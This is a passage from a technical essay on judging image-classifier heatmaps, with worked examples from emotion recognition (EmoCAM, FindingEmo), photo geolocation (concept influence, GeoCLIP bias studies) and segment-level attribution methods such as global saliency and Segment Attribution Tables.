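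Researchers knew before EmoNet that emotion datasets had this weakness. In *Contemplating Visual Emotions*, Panda, Zhang and colleagues (2018) designed tests to measure how biases in the existing datasets keep a classifier from generalizing. They also assembled about 268,000 stock photographs in 25 emotion categories, along with two datasets from Google and Flickr for studying bias. They report that classifiers trained on the stock photographs generalized significantly better than those trained on the older datasets. Stock photography is not a neutral record of human feeling, but this collection probably covers many more scenes than 2,187 videos do.

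Bias can also enter through the search engine. *EmoSet* (2023) searched the internet for emotion words and automatically labelled each image with the emotion behind the query. This produced 4.3 million images, or 3.3 million after duplicates were removed. A picture labelled "sadness" may therefore be any search result for "mourn" or "grieve", and many of those results probably show flowers or dark coats. Human annotators labelled EMOTIC, but some of its images came from Google queries that mixed places, activities and emotion words, as Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues describe in *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset* (2020). An earlier paper on the dataset, *EMOTIC* (2017), reports that the distribution of emotions differs between types of scene.

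An uneven distribution isn't necessarily a fault, since objects such as the bride's gown can be good evidence of emotion. A bouquet held out at a front door could be equally good evidence of surprise, so the association between "plant" and "surprise" may seem plausible once somebody looks at the photographs that produced it.

### What FindingEmo's photographs have in common

FindingEmo's images also came from a search engine. Mertens and colleagues wrote a program that queried DuckDuckGo with every combination of an emotion, a social setting and a word for people from three lists, such as "happy youngsters birthday". Each emotion was therefore paired equally often with each setting, but the results may not be as balanced. A search for surprised adults at a birthday will find plenty of them, whereas the same search for a workplace may return ordinary meetings. The program took the first 500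 results for each query, and later the first 1,000, and discarded images that were the wrong size or came from blacklisted sites such as stock-photo providers. It collected 1,041,105 images.

Two neural networks then helped to select which of these images the annotators saw. One removed unsuitable images, such as drawings. Its first version agreed with a human judge 77.6% of the time and a later version 83.6%. The other predicted the emotion in each image, and the system favoured images whose predicted emotion was rare. Mertens and colleagues added this second network because 35.9% of the early annotations were joy or a milder or stronger form of it, and another 23.0% were in the anticipation group. The share of joy fell to 28.4%, and sadness rose from 6.3% to 10.5%.

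The correction can also introduce bias, since images of rare emotions were included partly because a network rated them as typical. If that network had learned to associate surprise with garden parties, the annotators would have seen more garden parties. They could reject or relabel an image, but they could not ask for images of surprised people that the network had missed. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset inherits the internet's biases, and they did not analyse how it represents different groups of people.

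EmoCAM does not use the annotators' labels, so all this affects its table only through the mix of photographs. The simplest effect is that common objects fill every column. Here is an invented example in which EmoNet labels 100 of 1,000 photographs "Surprise" and another 100 "Excitement".

| | Plants and "Surprise" | Sports equipment and "Excitement" |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted in all 1,000 photographs | 300 (30%) | 40 (4%) |
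| Highlighted in the 100 with the label | 33 (33%) | 20 (20%) |
| Lift (second row divided by first) | 1.1 | 5 |

The raw percentages rank the pairs in the wrong order. A lift of 1.1 on 100 photographs could also easily arise by chance. A random draw of 100 of the 1,000 photographs would include 33 or more with a highlighted plant over a quarter of the time, but it would practically never include 20 with highlighted sports equipment.

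Lift can mislead when an object is rarely highlighted. An object highlighted in only two photographs, both labelled "Surprise", has a lift of 10, so a table of lifts should leave out objects highlighted in very few photographs. The highest possible lift also depends on how common the label is. It is 10 for a label that covers 100 of the 1,000 photographs, but only 2 for a label that covers 500. A fairer way to compare labels is to divide how often an object is highlighted in photographs with the label by how often it is highlighted in those without it. In the example, sports equipment is highlighted in 20% of the "Excitement" photographs and 2.2% of the others, a ratio of 9. For plants and "Surprise", the ratio is still only 1.1.

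EmoCAM's published matrix shows percentages. Doulfoukar and colleagues may have noticed "Plant" under "Surprise" because the entry stood out from the rest of its row, in effect comparing it with the base rate by eye. Dividing each entry by its row's average would make that comparison explicit and take a few minutes with their public code.

Some odd pairs would remain even after dividing by how common each object is, because lift doesn't correct for what else tends to appear with the object. For example, furniture could have a high lift for "Interest" even if EmoNet gives it no weight. People who look interested are often listening to somebody, and people who listen for long usually sit down. If EmoNet recognizes interest from a row of faces turned the same way, many of the photographs under "Interest" will also contain chairs.

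### Spillover and false detections

A skewed set of photographs can't produce this association alone, because an accurate heatmap would show low saliency on those chairs. The heatmap must also be assigning the chairs saliency that belongs to something else.

Suppose a tall plant stands behind a person's shoulder, and its box covers 20 cells of the heatmap. The person's face fills 6 of those cells, each with a heat of 1, and the other 14 each have a heat of 0.05. The average is (6 + 0.7) / 20, or 0.335, which is above EmoCAM's threshold of 0.3. The table therefore lists the plant as highlighted, although the plant itself has almost no heat. This error is even more likely with furniture, since a box around an occupied sofa also contains the people sitting on it.

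Spillover would raise furniture's score in every column, and dividing by the base rate would mostly remove the effect. Spillover produces an odd pair when people sit on furniture more often in the photographs with one label than in the rest, as they may well do under "Interest". To correct for this, one can exclude the boxes the detector already supplies for people and faces when scoring everything else. In the example, the plant's average would drop to 0.05. This would also discard some real evidence, such as a bouquet held in front of someone's chest, so it works better as a check on suspicious entries than as a standard step.

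The detector may also find plants that do not exist, because with a cut-off of 0.005, a region needs only a faint resemblance to a plant to count as one. False detections would pull the lift towards 1 if they were spread evenly over all photographs, but they are unlikely to be. Suppose the detector places a false plant on a highlighted region in 30% of outdoor photographs, where backgrounds are green and blurred, and in 5% of indoor ones. If 60% of the "Surprise" photographs are outdoors, compared with 30% of all photographs, false plants appear in 20% of "Surprise" photographs and 12.5% of all photographs, so false detections alone produce a lift of 1.6.

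Detectors also learn from photographs, and may learn to associate certain objects with certain surroundings. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that an ordinary image classifier needed the background to get the right answer on 35% of its test images. A detector that relies on context in a similar way might report a chair under anyone in a sitting posture. Doulfoukar and colleagues list their method's dependence on the detector as its first limitation. They point out that the detector is easy to replace, though checking fifty of the highlighted "plants" by hand would be even easier.

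### Changing one part at a time

If the odd pair has a single cause, replacing one component and rebuilding the table should reveal it. The table gives the expected result for "plant with surprise".

| Cause | EmoNet on new photographs | New classifier on FindingEmo | New detector | People left out of other boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed training frames | Stays | Disappears | Stays | Stays |
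| Skewed FindingEmo photographs, with spillover | Disappears | Stays | Stays | Disappears |
| False detections | Usually stays | Usually stays | Disappears | Usually stays |

The new photographs need to come from a different source, or they may repeat the old skew. Some of EMOTIC's photographs come from search queries much like FindingEmo's. The others come from COCO and ADE20K, general collections not assembled by searching for emotions. These would make a better test, though COCO has skewed pairings of its own. EmoSet is another candidate. *AICA-Bench* describes a human-annotated part of EmoSet made for predicting the emotion an image evokes, which is also what EmoNet predicts. Its annotations include object categories, so they could help check the detector.

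The new classifier should resemble EmoNet in everything except its training images. Mertens and colleagues have trained a similar classifier, an AlexNet with a new last layer that predicts FindingEmo's eight main emotion groups. But because it was trained on FindingEmo, it may have learned the dataset's skews. The same network trained on Panda and colleagues' stock photographs would be a cleaner comparison.

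In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for German traffic signs, using computer-generated images to control exactly what differed. They made six datasets of the same 82 signs, and each dataset had 500 training and 600 test images per sign. In three of the datasets, every sign stood in its most likely surroundings, so a wildlife warning had a natural background and a warning about children had an urban one. In the other three, the surroundings were random. Within each group of three, the camera angle was fixed in one dataset, varied moderately in another and varied strongly in the third.

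They trained three networks on each dataset and computed heatmaps for the same 16,400 test images, in which all signs stood in their typical surroundings. Besides Grad-CAM, they used Kernel SHAP, which scores image regions by covering different combinations of them. The rendering software supplied an exact outline of each sign, so the outlines contained no detection errors. The table shows how much of the positive heat fell on the sign when the camera angle did not vary in training.

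| Network | Kernel SHAP, random surroundings | Kernel SHAP, typical surroundings | Grad-CAM, random surroundings | Grad-CAM, typical surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% | 63.3% | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% | 61.9% | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 73.1% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

Networks trained with typical surroundings put more heat on the background in 15 of the 18 comparisons across networks, camera settings and heatmap methods. The bias in the training images therefore does affect the heatmaps, but usually only slightly. With Kernel SHAP, the difference never exceeded 2.6 percentage points over all signs together. The choice of network mattered much more. With the same training images, Grad-CAM put 54.7% of the heat on the sign for one network and 91.9% for another. Someone who compared EmoNet with a classifier of a different design could easily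 mistake such a difference for an effect of the training data.

The backgrounds also affected accuracy, but only slightly, because the task was easy. ConvNeXt-Small, trained with typical surroundings and a fixed camera angle, misclassified 0.11% of test images with typical surroundings and 0.20% of those with random surroundings. Whenever the test signs stood in their typical surroundings, networks trained on such images did better than the others. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background isn't inherently a fault. A driver who expects deer signs in a forest uses the same correlation, which fails only where the signs stand in unusual places.

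Sielemann and colleagues also found a reason for background heat that is unrelated to surroundings. Networks trained on signs of a single shape put a larger share of their heat on the sign than networks trained on all shapes. For triangular signs and Kernel SHAP, ConvNeXt-Small's share rose from 58.3% to 65.7%. This gain of 7.4 points is about twice the largest effect of surroundings on the same signs, which was 3.5 points. Their explanation is that a network must use the pixels on both sides of an edge to make out a sign's shape, which is unnecessary if all the signs have the same one. The single-shape networks also had only 25 signs to tell apart instead of 82, which may account for some of the change. Still, heat on a sofa could similarly come from the outline of the person sitting on it.

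### Tracing a prediction to training images

Replacing components can point to the training data without showing which training images are responsible. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes a way to find those images and highlight the relevant parts of each.

Training works by repeatedly adjusting a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of error, on the training images. The gradient of the loss for an image shows how the weights would have to change to reduce the error on that image. If a training image and a test image call for similar changes, learning from the first helps with the second, and if they call for opposite changes, it does harm. Bacha and George measure this with the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones:

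$$S=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z^{\text{test}}),\ \nabla_\theta L(z^{\text{train}})\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $z$ for an image with its label. They then calculate how $S$ would change with each pixel of the *training* image. This gives a heatmap of the parts of the training image that influenced the test prediction.

In their main demonstration, they trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows and added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, but not to the test images. The network learned to recognize sheep by the square and often labelled sheep without it as cows. On one of these misclassified sheep, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep itself. It could not have shown that the missing square caused the error, because a heatmap can only score what is in the picture. The most influential training images were sheep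 with the square, and the heatmaps over those images fell largely on the square.

A table of highlighted objects also can't show when a missing object affected the label. Suppose EmoNet had learned to classify pictures as exciting only when they contain a ball. It might then label a photograph of cheering fans "Surprise" because no ball is visible, and the heatmap would highlight something else in the photograph, possibly a hedge.

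The red square is easy to pick out because, unlike foliage, it always looks the same and sits in the same place. Bacha and George give a less artificial example, a sheep that a network mistook for a dog. The two most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian, which resembled the sheep, and one of a dog and a sheep together, in which the map highlighted the dog.

They also tested the maps on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. They kept only the 20% of a training image's pixels that the map scored highest, blanked out the rest, and trained the network for a single step. The loss on the matching test image fell by 0.08 on average. When they kept a random 20%, it rose by 0.08. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically clear at 70%. The maps thus pick out pixels that matter, at least for one small step of training.

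For EmoNet the calculation would be unusually simple, because only the last layer learned from the emotion frames. With the loss that classifiers normally use, and leaving aside the layer's constant terms, the score for that layer splits into two factors:

$$S=\cos(p-y,\ p'-y')\times\cos(h,\ h')$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the 4,096 values that AlexNet computes for the two pictures, $p$ and $p'$ are EmoNet's predicted probabilities, and $y$ and $y'$ are lists with a 1 for the picture's label and a 0 for every other emotion. A training frame has a strong influence if AlexNet computes similar values for it and the test photograph, and EmoNet's errors on the two pictures are similar or opposite.

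Only someone with access to the private frames could run this test. They would take the FindingEmo photographs that EmoNet labels "Surprise" and in which a plant is highlighted, and look up the most influential frames for each. If the heatmaps for those frames highlighted foliage from the same two or three videos, the association would probably come from the training data. If they highlighted open mouths and raised eyebrows, the plants in FindingEmo probably just happened to be nearby.

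## Photo geolocation: which parts of a scene give away the place

Photo geolocation means working out where a photo was taken using only the image. Unlike emotion recognition, it has correct answers, because many cameras save GPS coordinates with each photo. Researchers can therefore compare what a classifier highlights when it guesses well with what it highlights when it is hundreds of kilometres off. But common sense is much less help in deciding which objects a classifier should use.

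### Cells on a map

Neural networks have trouble predicting latitude and longitude directly. *PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016) instead divides the Earth's surface into thousands of cells and trains a network to pick the cell where a photograph was taken. Each cell is a label, so a heatmap can show which parts of the photograph contributed to a cell's score.

Small cells allow precise guesses but contain few training photographs. In *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation*, Theiner, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2021) keep a place as a cell only if enough training photographs come from it. Their cells follow real boundaries such as city limits, rivers and roads, so the classifier's answer is a named place, such as "la Sagrada Familia, Barcelona, Spain".

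In ordinary training, a guess in the next cell counts as just as wrong as one on another continent. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, give partial credit, with this target value for each cell:

$$y_i=\exp\left(-\frac{d_i-d_{\text{true}}}{75}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance in kilometres from the photo's location to the centre of cell $i$, and $d_{\text{true}}$ is the distance to the centre of the correct cell. A cell whose centre is 75 km farther away than the correct one gets 0.37, and one 300 km farther away gets 0.02. Using these values in a simple version of their system cut the average error from 990 km to 877 km. They probably also help the network learn cues shared across a region, such as vegetation.

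### Good cues that look odd

Most people are poor judges of which cues reveal where a photograph was taken because they are poor at locating photographs. On a standard set of 237 photographs, people came within 750 km of the right place 14% of the time, compared with 66% for the classifier that Theiner and colleagues examined with heatmaps.

Experts do far better, and their reasons are often surprising. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRC*, asked three top players of GeoGuessr, a game of locating street-level pictures, to write down how they reached their answers. The players named the right country in 90% to 97% of cases. One clue was a short bollard with a black cap, which is typical of Austria and the former Yugoslav countries. Another was a yellow and black pattern on the ends of a bridge, found in Panama. To someone who doesn't know these clues, linking a bollard with Austria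 looks as arbitrary as linking plants with surprise.

An expert-sounding cue can also be wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed one photograph in Germany because of the supposedly German design of a roadside post, but the road was in Czechia.

### The concept influence score

Theiner and colleagues devised a score called concept influence, which measures how strongly a heatmap highlights a named part of the scene. They compute the heatmap for the predicted cell with integrated gradients and average it over five noisy copies of the photograph to reduce speckle. A segmentation model then divides the photograph into parts and labels each with one of 150 concepts, such as "tower", "sky" or "grass".

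They keep the 1,000 pixels with the highest heatmap values, about 2% of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The score is the share of these pixels that fall in a concept, divided by the share of the picture that the concept covers:

$$ci(s)=\frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,e_{ij}}{\frac{1}{wh}\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is 1 if pixel $(i,j)$ belongs to concept $s$ and 0 otherwise, $e_{ij}$ is 1 if the pixel is among the $k=1{,}000$ hottest pixels and 0 otherwise, and $w$ and $h$ are the picture's width and height. An invented photograph of a tower shows how the formula works.

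| Concept | Share of picture | Hottest pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 10% | 300 | 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 |
| Sky | 50% | 500 | 0.50 / 0.50 = 1 |
| Street | 40% | 200 | 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5 |

This score is lift again, calculated over the pixels of one photograph rather than many photographs. A concept would score 1 if the hottest pixels were scattered at random, which gives the score a natural midpoint that EmoCAM's average heat per box lacks. Both measures favour small regions. Theiner and colleagues limit the problem by ignoring any concept that covers less than 5% of the picture, which caps their score at 20.

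Their interpretation of a score of 1 or less as little or no influence is too strong, because the sky in the example contains more of the hottest pixels than the tower does. The score measures how concentrated the heat is, not how much of it there is. It is also relative, because the area-weighted average of the scores in a fully labelled picture is always 1, so a very hot tower lowers the scores of everything around it.

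Another limitation is that the heatmap doesn't show whether an object counts for or against a location, because Theiner and colleagues square the values from each noisy copy of the image before averaging them. A palm tree that counts strongly against a cell in Norway can therefore score as high as a fjord that counts for it.

### High towers and low roads

They applied the score to 25,600 photographs from Flickr, using a standard classifier with 15,606 roughly square cells instead of their own named cells. They grouped the photographs by the size of the classifier's error and calculated each concept's median score in each group.

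| Concept | Error under 25 km | 25 to 750 km | 750 to 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 1.51 | too few photographs | too few photographs |
| Sky | 1.29 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| Building | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Mountain | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Person | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Car | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Grass | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Road | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Most of this seems reasonable, since towers, buildings and mountains differ from place to place, while grass and roads look much the same worldwide. The figure for towers comes from only 58 photographs. The groups also leave out the 43% or so of photographs for which the classifier's guess was more than 2,500 km from the true location. Those photographs would be the best place to look for misleading cues.

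The low score for roads is surprising because the expert players often cite road markings. Haas and colleagues also found markings highlighted in example heatmaps for their system. The low score is compatible with this evidence because most of a road is bare asphalt. Suppose a road covers 30% of a picture, its painted lines cover 1%, and the lines contain 100 of the hottest pixels while the asphalt contains none. The road scores 0.33. The lines alone would score 10, but they cover less than the 5% minimum, as would nearly every bollard and most road signs.

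The score for people rises as the guesses get worse. Theiner and colleagues suggest that people matter more when a photograph contains few clues to a specific place. The badly guessed photographs may also be of a different kind, such as a close-up of a friend in a restaurant, which is hard to locate and has little besides the person to highlight. The score for window panes rises even more steeply, from 1.04 to 2.13, perhaps because many of the hard photographs were taken indoors.

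### Why the sky scored high

The sky's high score is surprising, because a patch of blue says little about where a photo was taken. Theiner and colleagues suspected that the classifier was using the outlines of peaks and buildings against the sky, and that some of the heat fell on the sky's side of the edge. To check, they widened the outline of every concept by three pixels and recomputed the scores.

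Among the photographs located to within 25 km, the score rose by 0.44 for mountains and 0.34 for towers, but by 0.17 for buildings and 0.16 for the sky. Some of the rise may be automatic, because widening an outline can add more of the hottest pixels but can't remove any. Theiner and colleagues don't specify whether they also enlarged the area they divide by.

Still, the extra area can't account for the whole rise for mountains. Suppose a mountain covers 30% of a picture and has a level ridge that spans its full width. Three extra rows of 224 pixels add 672 pixels, which would contain about 13 of the hottest 1,000 if these were scattered at random. If the divisor stays the same, a rise of 0.44 means that the strip contains 132 of them, about ten times as many. This supports the idea that heat gathers just outside the outlines of mountains and, to a lesser extent, towers. Sielemann and colleagues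 explained some of the heat around traffic signs in the same way.

This is a less certain explanation for the sky's score. If the sky covers half of the same picture and has its median score of 1.29, it contains 645 of the hottest pixels. Without the strip along the ridge, it contains 513 of them in 48.7% of the picture, a score of 1.05. The skyline would then explain most of the excess over 1, but the rest of the sky would still be as hot as the average pixel and far hotter than grass. Shrinking the sky's outline by three pixels and measuring how far its score falls would be a more direct test.

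Buildings fit the explanation less well. Theiner and colleagues attribute the small rise for buildings to the variety within the category, and expect skyscrapers alone to show the effect. But in their appendix, skyscrapers have a median of only 0.30 before widening, although this comes from fewer than 50 photographs.

### Hiding and keeping the highlighted regions

Concept influence describes a heatmap without testing whether the classifier's prediction depends on the highlighted regions. Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) included such a test in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, a study inspired by GeoGuessr. They trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on 100,000 street-level photographs from France, India and Japan. It identified the correct country for 87.42% of the test photographs and for 86.3% of a separate set of 600 used to study the heatmaps.

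They computed heatmaps with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and SmoothGrad, and tried three segmentation models (MobileSAM, SAM 2 and SAM 3) for dividing the highlighted areas into pieces. Each piece's score is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three quantities: the fraction of the piece that lies on the hottest pixels, its average heat, and the heat at its centre. For example, values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 give a score of 0.71. A piece with a cold centre scores close to zero even if its edges are hot, which could exclude a road sign whose distinctive part is its border. They then cropped a slightly enlarged rectangle around each of the highest-scoring pieces.

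Two tests then measure how much the crops matter. The deletion test hides them and measures how far the classifier's accuracy falls, while the insertion test hides everything else and measures how much accuracy remains. Durrieu and colleagues repeated both tests with randomly placed crops of similar size and total area, ten times per photograph. In every combination they tried, accuracy fell further when the heatmap's crops were hidden than when random ones were, and stayed higher when only the heatmap's crops were kept.

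The highlighted regions are therefore informative for this classifier. Because both kinds of crop black out similar amounts, the comparison with random crops also addresses a common objection to such tests, that a network may make errors simply because pictures with pieces blacked out are unusual inputs.

But random crops are a weak baseline, since many of them contain only empty sky or asphalt. The heatmap's crops have higher saliency than random ones, and they also contain whole objects. A comparison with crops around randomly chosen *objects* would separate these two effects. If hiding those crops reduced accuracy almost as much, most of the effect would come from the segmentation model's isolation of whole objects.

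Comparing the segmentation models is even harder. SAM 2 did poorly in the deletion test, probably because it found few pieces and so hid less of each picture. SAM 3 found many more pieces and did best, but if it did so by covering more of the picture, its result is weak evidence of which pieces matter.

The tests also can't show which kinds of object the classifier uses. Durrieu and colleagues mention vehicles, walls, signs and road markings among the crops, but they didn't name each crop, and they hid all the crops in a photograph together. Suppose this lowered accuracy from 86% to 60%, while hiding random crops lowered it to 78%. The signs alone might account for the entire difference. Finding out would require hiding only the signs in every photograph that has them, then doing the same for walls and for vehicles. This would be fairly easy with SAM 3, because they prompted it with about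 200 phrases from a GeoGuessr guidebook, and each phrase could serve as a name.

The tests also cannot detect a spurious cue, which is by definition informative within its dataset. If all the photographs from India came from one car with a cracked windscreen, hiding the crack would lower accuracy, and the crack alone would be enough for the classifier to predict "India". The crack would score highly on both tests, but a classifier that relied on it would fail on photographs from any other car.

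The choice of countries also affects which objects are useful to a classifier. Writing alone separates France, India and Japan in many street scenes, and traffic keeps to the right in France and to the left in the other two. A classifier that had to tell Japan from South Korea might use different objects.

### Altering one named thing

Two other studies change a single named part of a scene. *HoloGeo* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an object detector to find a landmark, then masks it and compares a model's probabilities before and after. It focuses on misleading landmarks, such as the copy of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas. One of its measures, bias intensity, is the log probability of the place the landmark suggests when the landmark is visible, minus the log probability of that place when the landmark is masked. If a model gives Paris a probability of 60% with the tower visible and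 5% with it masked, the bias intensity is $\ln(0.60/0.05)$, or about 2.5.

This measures reliance but not harm, since the real Eiffel Tower would produce a high value as well. A second measure, bias harmfulness, therefore compares the right answer with the suggested one. If masking the tower raises Las Vegas from 30% to 80%, the calculation is:

$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.05}-\ln\frac{0.30}{0.60}=2.8-(-0.7)=3.5$$

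A positive value means the landmark moved the model's guess away from the true location. Zhou and Li's team collected 3,000 photographs on which both measures were high for one large model. GeoCLIP, a widely used geolocation system, placed 18% of them within 25 km of the true location, compared with 34.5% on a standard benchmark. The selection favours misleading landmarks, so the results don't measure how common they are, but they show that an association as plausible as "tower with Paris" can cause errors.

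In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) took 329 photographs from around the world and used an image generator to add a person to the foreground, varying the person's apparent race, gender and clothing. The added person should make no difference, because the location stays the same, but the share of photographs that GeoCLIP placed within 2,500 km of their true location fell from 81.9% to 55.3%.

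Some of that drop could come from the person blocking the view, or from unintended changes that the generator made to the background. To check, Niccoli and colleagues blacked out the person in the generated image and the same area in the original photograph. Accuracy was almost equal, at 72.7% and 73.4%. They estimate that, of the 26.6 points lost, 8.5 came from the blocked view, 0.7 from background changes, 8.4 from the face, and 9.0 from clothing, body and other visible features.

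Adding a person also seemed to move guesses toward the region associated with that person's race. When GeoCLIP's original guess lay outside that region, adding the person moved it inside 29.3% of the time. Some of those guesses may have moved there whoever was added, so the figure needs to be compared with how often adding a person of another race moves the guess to the same region.

The experiment's results fit the concept influence scores, which were higher for people in photographs with larger errors. In example heatmaps for GeoCLIP, the inserted person received more of the heat when the scene contained no landmark. Inserting the person also turned a correct guess into a wrong one more often in such scenes, 33.2% of the time compared with 26.0% when there was a landmark. Here, unlike in most of the emotion table, the heatmaps agree with the results from the altered photographs.

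### Traces of the camera and the car

Street-level photographs also contain clues that have nothing to do with the place itself. The expert players in Talreja and colleagues' study used enough of these clues that the study gave them a separate category, "meta information", which includes the Street View car, the quality of the camera and which roads Google has covered. *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a system that instructs its model to use such clues by identifying the generation of the Google car and distinctive features such as a snorkel (a raised air intake) or specks of dirt.

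Recognising traces such as Google's snorkel is skilful play in GeoGuessr, because all the pictures come from the same source. A classifier meant to locate holiday snaps would be learning a spurious association, since tourists' photographs don't show the snorkel. None of these studies measures how much an ordinary classifier picks up such traces without being told to, but the players' success shows that the traces can be learned.

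Some of the traces would never appear in a table of highlighted objects. A snorkel could have its own row if the segmentation model had a label for it, but a camera's colour balance affects every pixel. Colour can be a powerful cue. *Which Country is This?* (Menzner, Mittag and Leidner, 2024) describes a system that ranks 110 countries for a Street View scene using several sources of evidence, including lists of detected objects, the picture's colours and automatically written captions. The paper reports the average rank of the correct country, where 1 would be perfect, as these sources are removed one after another. Removing the object lists worsened the rank from 14.9 to 15.2, and later removing colour worsened it from 15.7 to 19.7.

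The comparison somewhat understates the usefulness of objects, because the captions still mentioned many of them after the lists were removed. Menzner and colleagues attribute the usefulness of colour to climate and vegetation, citing Ireland's green as an example. But if Google photographed a country with an older camera, its images would also have typical colours, and a colour histogram can't separate the camera's effect from that of climate and vegetation.

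The date of a photograph can also mislead a classifier. If the Street View car visited a town only in winter, the classifier may learn that snow means the far north. Haas and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding the month to the training captions, for example "This photo was taken in December." Together with captions about climate, compass direction and the side of the road people drive on, this lowered the median error from 49.4 km to 44.4 km. They didn't test the month separately, so its effect on errors caused by snow is unknown.

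Flickr photographs have a different weakness because the same places recur. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) compares the locations in commonly used training and test sets. For one Flickr test set, 93.7% of the locations lie within 1 km of a location in the training set MP16-Pro, and the median distance is 4 metres. Two pictures taken that close together may well come from the same photographer on the same afternoon, with the same camera and the same friends. A classifier could then locate the test picture by recognising something unrelated to the place, such as a friend's red coat.

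This may affect the concept influence scores, because Theiner and colleagues drew their training and evaluation photographs from the same Flickr collection. They made sure that no picture was in both. They also removed training pictures by photographers who appeared in one of their other test sets, but they don't describe doing this for the 25,600 evaluation photographs. Repetition may also contribute to the high scores for towers, since a classifier that has seen hundreds of pictures of one tower can recognize it without having learned anything about the region's architecture.

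The best check is to test a classifier on pictures from a different source than its training data. Haas and colleagues trained a second system, PIGEOTTO, on photographs from Flickr and Wikipedia, then tested it on a Street View collection in which 92% of the locations were more than 100 metres from any in the Flickr training data. It placed 65.7% of the pictures within 750 km of their true locations. Since it had never trained on Street View images, it can't have done so by learning which cars and cameras Google used in which places.

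## Actions and watermarked zebras: averaging heatmaps over named segments

Researchers who already suspect one particular object can outline it wherever it appears and average the heat inside the outline, without making a table of everything in the picture. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) did this with the ink marks that doctors draw on skin to show where to take a biopsy.

A segmentation model found ink in 66% of the 12,563 photographs, which covered seven groups of diagnoses. The share ranged from 48% for moles to 76% for actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by the sun. A classifier could therefore get some information about the diagnosis from the ink alone.

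The average heat on the ink isn't enough to tell whether a classifier relies on the ink. As Hinns and Martens point out, a value of 15, say, depends on the heatmap method, the photographs and the classifier, so it can only be interpreted by comparing it with another value. That value could be the heat on the diseased skin, or the heat on the ink in a classifier with different training. Pfau and colleagues made the second comparison by training the same type of network on the original photographs, on a balanced set with ink in 66% of the pictures for every diagnosis, and on a set with ink in every picture. In the last two sets, the presence of ink gives no clue to the diagnosis. They also had to rescale each network's heat by its own average and spread, because networks with similar confidence still produced differently distributed heat.

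The heat on ink varied more between diagnoses with the original photographs than with the balanced set (variance 0.007 against 0.003), but the difference was not statistically significant. Melanoma had some of the hottest ink, even though only 58% of melanomas had ink, which is below average. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink looks like dark pigment. If so, balancing the data would not remove the whole problem.

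Pfau and colleagues found a clearer difference with a cruder test, in which they painted over everything except the ink with a uniform colour. The network trained on the original photographs kept its prediction for 52% of the pictures, while the one trained on the balanced set switched to "Other" for 79% of them. A good diagnostic tool should not keep half its diagnoses when the skin is hidden, although some of the 52% may be pictures whose label was the network's default for a nearly blank image.

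### From one segment to a table

Global saliency only works for an object that somebody already suspects. The Segment Attribution Tables of Hinns and Martens apply the same average to many named segments at once, so that each segment can serve as a comparison for the others:

$$\mathrm{score}(s)=\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{p\in s}A(p)$$

Here $A(p)$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $p$, and $N_s$ is the number of pixels in segment $s$. EmoCAM averages heat in the same way, but over a box instead of an outlined segment. Segments may overlap, so heat on a dog's eyes also counts towards its head.

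Some heatmap methods give negative values to evidence against the label. Hinns and Martens average the pixel values in each segment and then drop any minus sign. A segment with values of 3, 3, 2 and 4 scores 3, while one with 6, −6, 5 and −5 scores 0. Dropping the signs before averaging would give the second segment 5.5 and rank it above the first. Averaging first therefore favours segments whose pixel values share a sign, even a negative one. A segment with values of −4, −4, −3 and −5 counts against the label but scores 4, more than either of the others. The table shows how strongly a segment counts, but not whether it counts for or against the label.

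In each picture, the segment with the highest score gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. Ranks avoid the scaling problem that Pfau and colleagues faced, but they treat a segment that scores slightly higher than the next the same as one that scores ten times higher.

The next step is to combine the ranks over many pictures, in which the segmentation model will have found different segments. Relative aggregation averages a segment's rank over only the pictures in which the model found it. Absolute aggregation includes every picture and ranks a missing segment just below the lowest-ranked segment found in that picture. This invented example has three pictures of dogs.

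| Segment | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Relative average | Absolute average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongue | 1 | not found (4) | not found (4) | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Eyes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Ears | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Nose | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The tongue ranks first by one method and last by the other. Absolute aggregation favours segments the model finds often, and the published charts penalize missing segments even more than this rule would. The twelve average ranks in each of the main ImageNet charts add up to 78, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 12, so each missing segment must get the average of the remaining places. If the model finds six of the twelve segments in a picture, each missing one counts as 9.5th rather than 7th.

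### Eyes, sirens and stripes

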